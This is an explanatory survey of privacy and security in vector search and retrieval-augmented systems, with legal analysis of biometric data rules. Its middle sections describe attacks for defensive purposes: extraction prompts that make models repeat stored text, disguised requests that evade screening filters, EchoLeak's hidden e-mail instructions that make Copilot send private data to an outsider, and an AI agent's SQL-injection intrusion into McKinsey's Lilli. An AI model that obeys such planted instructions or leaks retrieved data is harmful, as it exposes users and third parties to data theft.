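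Separate keys suit a phone or a passport gate, which checks one face against one template. They are awkward for searching a large gallery. Because the face being searched for is unidentified, the software must transform the query with every person's key in turn, and the shortcuts that make face search fast don't work across templates with different keys. The search system also needs access to all the keys, so an intruder who gets into it could take them along with the templates. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues tested this case.

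### Encrypted and split storage

Ordinary encryption protects the data on a stolen disk with little overhead. But software has to decrypt the vectors to compare them, so an intruder may be able to read them in memory while the system is running. Microsoft dealt with this in Recall by searching inside a protected part of memory. Another approach is to compare the vectors without decrypting them.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. For example, it can add an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 4 to get an encrypted 7 without decrypting any of them. Comparing two vectors of length 1 takes only multiplication and addition, so a host can compute an encrypted similarity score and send it to whoever holds the key. In principle, matching is as accurate as it would be without encryption, except for small losses if the software rounds or compresses the vectors to save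 time.

The main drawback is speed, because encrypted calculations take far more computing than ordinary ones. Encrypted data also takes up more space. The shortcuts for searching large indexes are harder to use, because they rely on moving from one vector to its nearest neighbour, and the host can't see which one is nearest.

Encryption also requires someone to keep the decryption key safe. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues rejected homomorphic encryption for a face recognition system used to distribute humanitarian aid, because it needs too much computing and because nobody can guarantee the safety of a decryption key in a volatile setting. Encryption adds much less protection when one company both hosts the data and holds the key, since a thief then has to break into only one organisation instead of two.

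A third possibility is to divide each vector among several organisations, but how they divide it matters a lot. Putting half of the numbers on one server and half on another is a poor method, because each half still describes the face. Han and colleagues found that portraits reconstructed from half a template kept the general structure of the face. With less than 30% of the numbers, 32.5% of the portraits still passed one of the face recognition systems, compared with 76% for whole templates.

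Secret sharing avoids this by making each part look random. Suppose one of the stored numbers is 7. The software picks a random number, say 45, for the first organisation and gives −38 to the second, because 45 − 38 = 7. Neither number reveals anything about the 7. Yet the two organisations can still calculate with it. To multiply it by 3, they multiply their own numbers and get 135 and −114, which add up to 21. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that every possible share is equally likely.)

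World, an identity project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses this technique for iris scans. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and computes an iris code, which World checks against the codes of everyone who has already joined so that nobody can sign up twice. World splits the codes into shares that separate organisations hold. Together they compute whether a new code is too similar to an old one, without any of them seeing a complete code. They exchange a lot of data for every check, which makes the system slower and more expensive than a normal database. The codes are protected only as long as the organisations don't pool their shares, by choice or under a court order, and nobody breaks into enough of them to combine the shares.

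World's system has an advantage over face search because it only has to check whether a person has joined before, and a yes or no reveals little. Face search can't be limited in this way. A police officer who uses Clearview wants to see the matching pictures and the pages they came from, so the system has to show the sensitive information.

### Hiding the query

Private retrieval protects the person searching an index, whereas the methods described so far protect its contents. One example is Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, which helps people find landmarks in their own photographs. The phone turns the part of a picture that may show a landmark into a vector, then encrypts the vector homomorphically and sends it to Apple. Apple's server compares the encrypted vector with an index of landmarks and returns an encrypted answer that only the phone can read. By design, Apple learns neither what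 was in the photograph nor what the search found.

This does not protect the index, which Apple's server can read. That hardly matters for landmarks, whose appearance is public, but it would matter for a gallery of faces. Shadow queries, by contrast, make it harder for a host to work out what the documents contain, but the host still receives a vector of each question and could try to invert it. A hospital that rents a vector database might need both kinds of protection, because its doctors' questions can be as sensitive as its records.

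Hiding the query also makes abuse harder to detect. If a face search company couldn't see whose face its customers were looking for, it couldn't leak the names of suspects or pass a journalist's searches to a government. It also couldn't notice that one customer had searched for the same woman 40 times. The company's log would show that an account had made a search, but not whom it was for, so an investigator would have to rely on records that the customer kept. Hiding the query is worthwhile for landmark searches, but for face searches it removes one of the few ways to catch a stalker who pays for an account.

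Encryption and template protection are meant to protect against thieves and hosts who look at data they should leave alone. They don't prevent false matches or misuse by authorised users, because the search is only useful if it gives those users the same results as an unprotected one. If Detroit's police had searched an encrypted gallery, an accurate encrypted comparison would have returned the same photograph of Porcha Woodruff. An officer who looks up a former partner would also get the correct result.

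## Document stores behind language models

Encryption doesn't stop a search system from showing a document to the wrong employee. Retrieval corpora are especially exposed to this because they often hold records that the language model never saw in training, such as personnel files, medical notes and e-mail. A model used by millions of people can't reveal what happened at one company's disciplinary hearing last month unless it has access to the corpus, but a thief could read the files without the model. By the removal test, almost all of the risk to the people described in the corpus comes from the corpus itself.

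### A question about pay

Suppose a company indexes its shared drives so that staff can ask an assistant about the files. The indexing software has to open every file, so the IT department runs it under an administrator's account. The two million passages it embeds include a few from a spreadsheet called "Pay review 2026", which only the human resources department is allowed to open.

An engineer, Maya, asks what senior engineers in the Leeds office earn, expecting to see a pay scale. The retriever finds the five passages closest to her question, and the top one comes from the spreadsheet. The language model then writes that senior engineers in Leeds earn between £62,000 and £81,000, and that Tom Reid is the best paid. Maya hasn't broken any rule. The shared drive would have blocked her from opening the spreadsheet, but the index holds a copy of its text without the restriction.

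Copying file permissions into the index would keep the assistant from showing people documents they aren't allowed to open, but it wouldn't help if the permissions were wrong from the start. For example, a manager may have once shared a confidential spreadsheet with the whole company to save time, then left it nine folders deep. Any employee could have opened it, but only if they knew it existed and where to look. The assistant searches by meaning and answers in a sentence, so the file is no longer protected by being hard to find.

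When an assistant reveals a document because somebody else set its permissions wrongly, correcting those permissions is the right remedy. But a large company may have thousands of these mistakes, and a good search tool exposes all of them on the day it launches. Before the launch, the operator can use the tool to find them by logging in as an ordinary employee, asking about salaries, dismissals and sick leave, and correcting the permissions on whatever comes back.

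### Checking permissions before or after the search

An index can store a list of permitted groups with each passage. The software can then use these lists to limit the search to passages the user may read, or it can search everything and discard the forbidden passages afterwards.

Filtering afterwards is easier to add to an existing system, but it can leave the user with nothing. Suppose the software retrieves ten passages, and the user may read a share *a* of the passages near the question. If each passage has the same independent chance of being readable:

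chance that no passage is left = (1 − a)^10

| Share the user may read | Passages left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2 | 11% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% |

Retrieving 100 passages instead of ten helps, because a user who may read 5% of the corpus then keeps five on average and ends up with none only 0.6% of the time. But real permissions come in clusters. The passages closest to a question about pay may all come from the same restricted spreadsheet, so the search can fail even for someone who is allowed to read most of the corpus. For this reason, Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a practitioner's guide to designing these systems, recommends enforcing access during retrieval.

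Filtering after the search is also less secure. If the filter runs before the language model receives the retrieved passages, the restricted text stays out of the answer, but a notice such as "three results hidden" would still confirm that the company has documents on the subject. If the filter runs on the finished answer, it has to detect restricted information, such as a salary, that the model may have reworded or averaged with other figures.

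Checking permissions first has drawbacks too. The index uses a copy of the permissions, which goes out of date. If someone leaves human resources on Monday and the index updates on Friday, they can search personnel files for four more days. Checking first also makes fast search harder, because skipping forbidden vectors can break the routes through a graph index, much as deleting them can. A sensible compromise is to filter first with the stored permissions, then check the few remaining passages against the file system's current permissions before the model reads them.

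Tests of how much text people can extract from a corpus suggest that it is a bad idea to leave the permissions unchanged and just tell the language model not to reveal salaries.

### How much a user can extract

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, ran some of the early tests. They filled one store with 500,000 e-mails from the US energy company Enron and another with 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. They sent each store 250 questions designed to make the language model repeat what it had retrieved. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 116 of the questions to the e-mail store, or 46%, produced text copied from it.

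That is a high success rate per question, but the questions produced only 208 distinct outputs that closely matched stored text, equal to about 0.04% of the e-mails. Someone looking for a particular subject needs much less than the whole store, though. Zeng and colleagues asked 250 questions about specific diseases and obtained 148 extracts from patients' conversations about those diseases.

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) compared six published attacks on newer models, with 200 questions per attack. If a system retrieves five passages per question, 200 questions can expose at most 1,000 passages, and the researchers measured leakage as a share of that maximum. The best attack reached 88.3% on the Enron e-mails when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote them, the same attack reached only 6.8%, but a different attack reached 64.4%. Low leakage under one attack is therefore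 weak evidence that a system is safe.

The researchers found that a simple product predicts the result fairly well:

leakage ≈ coverage × compliance

Coverage is the number of different passages that an attack's questions retrieve, as a share of the maximum. Compliance is the share of questions for which the model repeats retrieved text. The best attack had 88.4% coverage and 100% compliance with Gemini, and multiplying the two gives 88.4%. With DeepSeek it had 75.4% coverage and 12% compliance, which gives 9%, close to the measured 6.8%. An operator can lower either factor, but permission checks lower coverage regardless of how the model behaves.

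Leakage may get worse as models improve. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is perfect). Systems that stuck more closely to the retrieved documents also leaked more, but operators want this quality because it reduces invented answers. Developers can train models to refuse requests to reveal stored documents, so newer models won't necessarily leak more than older ones.

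Filters on requests can greatly reduce leakage, but attackers can get round them. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a second language model that screened incoming questions cut leakage from five of the six attacks to below 1%. When the researchers disguised the requests as ordinary tasks, leakage rose to as much as 59.6% with the screen still running. Adding a filter on the answers reduced the highest figure to 30%. Zeng and colleagues had earlier tried summarising the passages before the model read them. This roughly halved the leakage from random questions but sometimes increased the number of personal details that targeted questions revealed, since a good summary keeps the important facts.

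These percentages depend on how researchers test and count. In a test on stores of pictures and text, *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) found that the share of the store an attacker reached depended largely on how many questions the attacker could ask. *Mind the Hook* (2026) describes scoring errors in both directions, such as counting the phrase "Social Security" as a leaked secret, or crediting a defence only because the scoring software ignores the placeholders that the defence inserts. Counting exact matches can also miss leaks. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), people judged that 100 of 200 outputs disclosed something sensitive, but exact matching caught only 88 of those 100.

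A person can also try to find out whether a particular document is in the store without extracting any text. This is called a membership test, and one way to do it is to ask questions that the system could answer only if it had that document. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several such tests. If the store belongs to an HIV clinic, the presence of someone's referral letter reveals their diagnosis. Membership tests are also useful to people who want to check whether a company has indexed their work without permission.

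If the software checks permissions before searching, an employee who tries to extract documents through the model gets only those they could already open. A public chatbot is harder to protect because all its customers search the same documents. Its operator should assume that a patient customer can eventually copy most of them.

### Planted documents and EchoLeak

Permission checks are meant to stop users from reading documents they have no right to see, but someone who can add a document to the corpus may be able to use another person's access rights. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions a planted document must meet. It must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and it must cause the language model to give the answer the attacker wants. A false refund policy in a shop's help pages could do both.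 The attacker needs no access to the model, and a small amount of text may be enough.

A planted document can also contain instructions. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of an Israeli security company, reported a flaw they called EchoLeak to Microsoft. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's e-mail and files to answer questions. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that e-mail while answering a question, the instructions could make it send private information from its context to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

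Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past several protections in turn, including a classifier Microsoft had built to detect planted instructions. Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that customers didn't need to do anything and that there was no evidence anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

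Checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read the information that leaked. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, points out that the same weakness had already appeared in a dozen other products. It arises whenever a system combines private data, text from untrusted people and a way to send data out. An operator can remove one of the three, for example by leaving external e-mail out of the corpus that staff use for confidential questions, or by stopping the assistant's answers from loading anything from outside addresses. Both are more dependable than relying on a classifier to recognise every malicious instruction.

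### The intrusion into McKinsey's Lilli

An intruder who reaches the database directly doesn't need to trick the language model. More than 40,000 employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use its internal assistant, Lilli, to search the firm's research and work on client projects. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published by the start-up CodeWall on 9 March 2026, describes how CodeWall's AI agent got into Lilli's production database on 28 February. It reports that 22 of more than 200 access points required no login, and that one of those had an SQL injection flaw, an old type of error that lets outsiders send commands to a database. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that the attack took two hours and 20 dollars' worth of computing.

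CodeWall reported that it could read 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text, and the details of 57,000 user accounts. It also listed 728,000 files and 3.68 million passages from the retrieval corpus. McKinsey confirmed the flaw and fixed it within hours of learning about it. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), the firm said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, had found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

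The two accounts can both be true. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (Kiledjian, 2026) distinguishes between what an intruder could have reached, what they opened and what they took. CodeWall's numbers mostly describe what an intruder could have reached, and it published no evidence that outsiders could use to check them. They might be row counts reported by the database, which would not mean that anyone had read the rows. CodeWall also sells security testing, so it benefits from a dramatic story. But its founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication, so an enormous exaggeration seems unlikely.

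The clearest dispute is over the files. CodeWall wrote that the database held a direct download address for each one. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the files themselves were in separate storage and "never at risk". CodeWall told the newspaper that its agent had automatically stopped trying to access files. The agent therefore seems to have seen a list of file names, some of them sensitive, but nothing shows that it opened the files.

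Storing the original documents separately protects them less than it seems to, because a retrieval corpus holds copies of their text. CodeWall's count of 3.68 million passages works out to about 37 for each of the roughly 100,000 documents that Lilli searches, which is plausible for long reports. If the count is right, an intruder could have read McKinsey's research in pieces without opening an original file.

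The chat messages may have been even more sensitive, because consultants' questions can reveal which companies are planning a merger. An assistant that keeps its conversations builds a second store alongside the documents, and these records accumulate automatically until somebody sets a limit.

The intruder could also write to the database, which held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that control how the assistant answers. Changing them could have altered the advice every consultant received. CodeWall claims that a change would leave no trace, but Kiledjian considers this too absolute because some companies log changes to their databases. McKinsey's statement doesn't address the prompts. Keeping the prompts in a separate store with a record of every change would at least prevent one flaw from exposing both the documents and the instructions.

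### Is a separate store safer than training?

A company that wants a model to use its documents can train the model on them or keep them in a separate store, which is easier to control. In its October 2025 guidance, the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, explains that an operator can give different roles access to different parts of a vector database, whereas nobody can control which users get which information out of a model's weights. The authorities therefore accept that a store may hold even health data and criminal records if it meets the legal requirements, as long as nobody trains the model on them. Operators can also delete entries automatically when a retention period ends, though a later section discusses whether the data really disappears.

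*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to copyright. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on text in the public domain or under a permissive licence. They put legally riskier text, such as books and news, in a datastore that the model consults when it runs. If an author objects, the operator can remove the work from the datastore without retraining the model.

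One version of SILO goes deeper than ordinary RAG. Its datastore records which word followed each stretch of text. To predict the next word, the software finds similar stretches and mixes their next words with the model's own prediction:

P(word) = λ × P_store(word) + (1 − λ) × P_model(word)

Here λ is the weight given to the store. If λ is 0.3, a word that the store gives a probability of 80% and the model alone gives 10% has a combined probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. If the operator removes the book and the store's probability for the word drops to 10%, the combined probability falls back to the model's 10%.

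SILO did badly on kinds of text that its licensed training data didn't cover. Adding the datastore, from which texts can be removed, closed about 90% of the gap with a model trained on a much broader collection. This is a strong result for removable data, but SILO was a small model, and the test measured how well it predicted text, not how well it answered questions. Removing a book from the datastore also doesn't remove long quotations from it in other people's articles.

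Data in a document store can be easy to extract as well as easy to delete. Zeng and colleagues attacked both a store of Enron e-mails and a model whose training data included Enron e-mails, which allows a rough comparison. They extracted 306 e-mail addresses, phone numbers and web addresses from the model with 5,000 prompts, or about 6 per 100 prompts. From the store, they extracted between 107 and 256 personal details with 250 prompts, or 43 to 102 per 100. Different models wrote the answers in the two tests, so the exact ratio means little, but the unprotected store clearly leaked far more readily. The argument for a separate store depends on the operator using the controls that a store allows.

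Adding a document store can reduce how much a model leaks from its training data. In the same study, the number of e-mail addresses extracted from the training data fell from 245 to between 2 and 4 when the model was given retrieved passages. But that test used only single questions. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) tested three older open models in ten-turn conversations. Retrieval reduced the leakage of memorised contact details by 74–83% when the system discarded each turn, but by only 26–38% when it kept the whole conversation, as most chatbots do. Keeping only the previous turn affected leakage almost as much as keeping them all.

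Khaderi and colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. The random passages produced at least 91% of the reduction when the system did not retain earlier turns, and about half or more when it did. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model additional text, whatever its subject. The reduction is a welcome side effect, but not a good reason to put sensitive documents into a store.

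The Datenschutzkonferenz adds two warnings. The first is that turning documents into embeddings may itself be a new purpose. A company that collected job applications to fill a post may need to justify making them searchable by meaning for a language model. The guidance doesn't settle when this is the case, but asks operators to check. (Later sections deal with purpose limitation in law.)

The second warning is that the language model may connect retrieved data with what it memorised in training. Suppose a hospital removes the name from a patient's notes but keeps the details that she is the mayor of a small town and broke her hip at a ski race. If the model memorised a news report about the accident, it may in effect be able to identify her. Operators usually don't know which people a model has information about, and the connection may influence an answer without appearing in it. The authorities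 want operators to look for effective countermeasures at the design stage but don't name one for this problem. A smaller model, which they recommend considering for other reasons, may have memorised information about fewer people.

### Dangerous knowledge

The separation that makes personal data easier to delete can also undermine a safety measure. Some developers try to make models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. These models had much less knowledge of the subject but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

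However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which is how a retrieval system provides it. Filtering therefore moves much of the risk from the weights to the documents a user can connect. A filtered model with a good collection of hazardous papers is close to an unfiltered model, at least for answering questions. The tests didn't measure whether anyone could carry out the laboratory work.

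This weakens the case for filtering most when the documents are public and the model can search the web, because filtering then adds little more than the inconvenience of a search. Filtering is worth more when the important details are in unpublished results or restricted databases, because the user must obtain those too. A search company or laboratory can also refuse a request for documents, but nobody can take back the knowledge in open weights once people have downloaded them.

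A well-organised hazardous corpus is a risk even if every paper in it is public, because someone has already found and sorted them. SILO's design has a similar drawback, because its datastore can be detached from the model, so a thief can attach it to a different one.

### Choosing what goes into a corpus

An operator's most effective decision about a corpus is what to leave out. Salary files do not belong in a company-wide index, even one with good permission checks, because a single wrong setting would expose them. A separate index for the human resources department costs little more to run and limits the damage from a mistake. Hazardous research can also go into its own index that only a few listed people may search and that has no connection to a general assistant.

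Removing names before indexing protects people even if someone steals the entire store, but it makes some searches impossible. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, notes that if the system needs personal information to find the right passage, the operator may have to remove it after retrieval instead. For example, a doctor who searches by patient name needs the name in the store. If the language model doesn't need the name, the software can replace it before the passage leaves the hospital for an outside AI company. This protects the patient from that company but not from someone who breaks into the hospital's database.

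Bodea and colleagues also found that few of the papers specify exactly which leak is to be prevented. Operators can be more specific by writing down, for each corpus, who may search it, who can add text to it and which outside companies receive its passages. Maya's employer would have kept the pay review out of the index just by asking who could search it.

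## Laws on collecting data and keeping the database

An employer can decide what goes into an index of its own files, but people who appear in somebody else's index usually have no say in what it contains unless a law gives them one. Laws on collecting records and keeping an index apply even if nobody runs a search, but most cover only what the law counts as personal data.

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has kept a very similar version since leaving the EU. The GDPR defines personal data as any information about a living person whom somebody can identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A photograph of a named person clearly qualifies, but it is less obvious whether model weights and vectors do.

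### Is a model personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority has argued that a language model contains no personal data. Its discussion paper, HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), reasons that training breaks text into fragments and leaves nothing in the weights that points to a particular person. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) describes this as the lack of a direct, targeted association to individuals. If the authority is right, people cannot demand that a developer delete information about them from the weights. They can still ask for the system's inputs and outputs to be corrected or deleted, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* explains.

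The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view that December. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that some models trained on personal data are anonymous and others aren't, so authorities must judge each one separately. According to the summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data from the model itself or get such data by asking it questions. Some models can never pass this test, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, an example Privacy-Web gives from the opinion.

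The EDPB's position fits the evidence better. Zeng and colleagues extracted hundreds of contact details from a model trained on Enron's e-mails, and Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), accepts that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. But the Hamburg authority has a practical point, because deletion requests are hard to carry out when nobody knows which weights hold the information.

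A face embedding model that only turns pictures into 512 numbers has a fairly good chance of passing the EDPB's test, though its developer would have to show that nobody can use the model to recover faces from the training photographs. The general image model that picked the right name from 500 candidates would be less likely to pass, at least for the people it can name.

Under the EDPB's opinion, if a developer trained a model unlawfully but the finished model is truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, though the data protection authority can still punish the developer for the training.

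### When a vector counts as personal data

An index entry that leads back to a person's photograph or file is personal data for the operator that holds both. Face templates get extra protection as biometric data, which the GDPR defines as personal data that results from specific technical processing, concerns a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, and allows or confirms that person's unique identification.

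According to the GDPR's preamble, a photograph meets this definition only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. A company can therefore hold a million holiday pictures under the general rules, but once it computes templates from them to identify people, it needs one of the few exceptions that the GDPR allows for sensitive data. A company that computes general image vectors to find duplicate pictures probably doesn't need an exception, because the stricter rule covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone.

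The law is less clear about vectors that an operator sends to an outside host without names or pointers. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which didn't have the key to the codes.

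The court ruled that coded data may be personal data for the body that holds the key but anonymous for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anybody. The Board still had to tell people, when it collected their comments, that Deloitte might receive them, because the comments were personal data for the Board.

Suppose a hospital embeds its clinical notes and stores the vectors with a cloud company. The vectors are personal data for the hospital, which must tell its patients about the host. Whether they are personal data for the host depends on whether it could use them to identify patients. Tsai and colleagues recovered 70% of the diseases from vectors of clinical notes, but a disease without the patient's name may not identify anyone. If the notes contain names or unusual events, reconstructing the text from the vectors might identify the patient. Face templates are much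 harder to call anonymous, since someone could reconstruct a portrait from a template and run a face search with it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor objected in February 2026 that this goes further than the court did. The proposal would also reward a company for splitting an index between two firms so that neither could identify anyone alone, which reduces the danger only while the firms keep their parts separate. Another part of the package would make it easier to use biometrics to confirm someone's identity if that person alone controls the template, as when a phone recognises its owner.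 None of this becomes law unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

In the US, the leading case on people who never joined a service is *Zellmer v. Meta*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in June 2024. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's software computed a "face signature" for each face in a new picture, compared it with the templates of users who had turned on tag suggestions, and then discarded the signature. Zellmer sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law. The court ruled that the law covers only data that can identify someone, and Zellmer had not challenged Meta's evidence that these signatures couldn't.

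The decision makes sense for a vector that exists for a fraction of a second and matches nobody in the gallery. But the vector contains the same kind of numbers as a stored template, and it would identify Zellmer if someone compared it with a gallery that included him. The EDPB is stricter about such cases. Under its guidelines on video cameras, for example, a hotel that scans every guest's face to spot its VIPs needs consent from all the guests, not only the VIPs.

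| What someone holds | GDPR | Illinois biometric law |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a known person | Personal data | Not covered |
| Stored face template | Biometric data | Covered if it can identify someone |
| Face vector discarded after a search | Biometric data | Not covered in *Zellmer* |
| Vector of a text about a person | Depends on whether the holder can identify the person | Not covered |
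| Model weights | Decided case by case | Probably not covered |

### Why public pictures aren't free to index

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis to collect personal data. A company that scrapes the web can't ask billions of people for consent, so it usually relies on its "legitimate interests". Its aim must be lawful, it must need the data for that aim, and the harm to the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interests. To collect biometric data, it also needs an exception, such as the one for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves.

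In 2021, the UK charity Privacy International and its partners filed complaints against Clearview. The charity's account of them, *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, argues that neither route is open to the company. Its argument about public data is convincing. Many people appear in pictures that somebody else posted, like the abuser whom Clearview found in the background of a stranger's photograph. Even people who post their own portraits publish only a picture, not a template. The exception doesn't fit Clearview's gallery because the gallery includes people who never chose to be in it, which is also what makes it valuable.

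Ordinary search engines also index personal data without asking, which Clearview could cite in its defence. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice allowed search engines some leeway with sensitive data, mainly by letting them deal with it when someone requests removal. But a search engine's operator can cite a public interest in finding information, and doesn't have to measure anyone's face to index a page. Searching for a person's name is also unlikely to turn up pages that don't include it.

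The Dutch authority fined Clearview in 2024 mainly because the company had no legal basis for processing personal data. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists further breaches. Clearview handled biometric data unlawfully, failed to inform people, left two requests for access unanswered and had no representative in the EU.

Privacy International raised purpose limitation, which is not on that list. The rule bars an organisation from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. It works well against an employer that uses job applications as training data. It is harder to apply to a scraper, which can say that it collected the data for face search from the start, so the lack of a legal basis is the simpler objection.

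Courts in Canada have reached a similar result on different grounds. British Columbia's privacy law lets companies collect some "publicly available" information without consent, and the rules list sources such as magazines, books and newspapers. In February 2026 the province's Court of Appeal accepted the privacy commissioner's view that social media isn't among them. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, the reasoning was that authors create the contents of a newspaper, while users create most of what appears on social media. The court also upheld a finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose, partly because its reasons for using the pictures were unrelated to people's reasons for posting them.

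In 2025, however, an Alberta court ruled that the province's similar limits on public data violated freedom of expression because they also applied to ordinary search engines. The court still found Clearview's purpose unreasonable. As BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026) points out, the British Columbia commissioner had not addressed the free expression argument, so the issue may come up again in another case.

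### Consent in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires a private company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric identifiers, explain why and for how long, and get a written release first. The company may not sell the data. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data within three years of a person's last contact with the company. The act exempts contractors while they work for state or local government agencies in Illinois.

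BIPA has had a large effect because people can sue without waiting for a regulator. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that each scan could be a separate violation, so someone who scanned a finger at work twice a day for 500 days could have claimed at least a million dollars. Illinois amended the law in 2024 to allow one recovery per person. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court has applied this limit to cases already pending.

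The limit helps employers, who scan the same few hundred people thousands of times, more than it helps owners of scraped galleries, which include far more people. At $1,000 per person, a gallery with a million Illinois residents could still cost its owner $1 billion.

### The EU's ban on scraped face databases

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

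In its February 2025 guidelines on the ban, the Commission defines a database as any collection organised so that a computer can search it quickly, even if the collection is temporary or also has other purposes besides face recognition. Scraping is "untargeted" if it collects as much as it can without looking for particular people. The ban therefore doesn't cover police who use a tool to look for pictures of one suspect, although other laws apply to them. The Commission also says that posting a picture of oneself on social media isn't consent to appear in a face recognition database.

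The ban doesn't cover scraping voices or scraping without an AI system. It also doesn't cover collecting faces to train a model that draws fictional people, since nobody can use the result to recognise a real person. The guidelines don't bind courts, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

The ban covers the tool that builds the gallery but not the embedding model. This is sensible because the gallery is much harder to replace than the model. However, the article doesn't mention keeping or searching an existing gallery, so an operator that scraped billions of faces before 2025 and then stopped would answer mainly to the GDPR.

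The ban may also have little effect on Clearview, which has no clients in the EU. The AI Act generally applies to companies outside the EU only if they offer their systems there or somebody uses the results there. PimEyes, which sells searches to the public, is much more exposed to the ban. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* also raises the concern that the act's exemptions for national security could leave companies with government contracts a reason to keep scraping.

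### Rules that depend on size

China requires organisations with large face galleries to register them. Since 1 June 2025, an organisation that stores face data on 100,000 people has had to register with the provincial internet regulator or a higher one within 30 working days of reaching that number. It must describe its purpose, how much data it stores and how it protects the data, and submit an assessment of the effects on privacy. Registration lets the government know where large galleries are, but the rules don't ban them. Research and the training of algorithms are exempt.

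The US Justice Department's bulk data rule, which took effect in April 2025, bans selling Americans' sensitive data to buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. It also puts security conditions on some other deals, such as hiring a supplier in one of those countries. The rule applies to biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 Americans within 12 months, and to health records of more than 10,000.

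A face template takes 2,048 bytes, so templates for 1,000 people take about 2 megabytes, less than many single photographs, and templates for 100,000 people take about 205 megabytes. An inspector looking for suspiciously large files would miss both databases.

The US rule applies even if the data is encrypted or has no names attached, but under *EDPS v SRB* the same file might not be personal data for a recipient that can't identify anyone. The US rule protects better against a hostile government, which may hold other databases to link the data to and can keep an encrypted file until it finds a way to read it. But if the rule applied to every hospital and cloud host, they would have no legal incentive to remove names.

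Thresholds spare small organisations a lot of paperwork, but the number of people in an index doesn't reliably show how much harm it can do. A list of 300 patients at an HIV clinic falls below the US thresholds, but a theme park's gallery of season-ticket holders might easily exceed them. An operator might also try to stay below a threshold by dividing one gallery among several companies.

### Fines against Clearview

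Clearview is the best test of whether these laws work because regulators in many countries have examined the company and mostly agreed that it broke the law. The table lists the main decisions in Europe.

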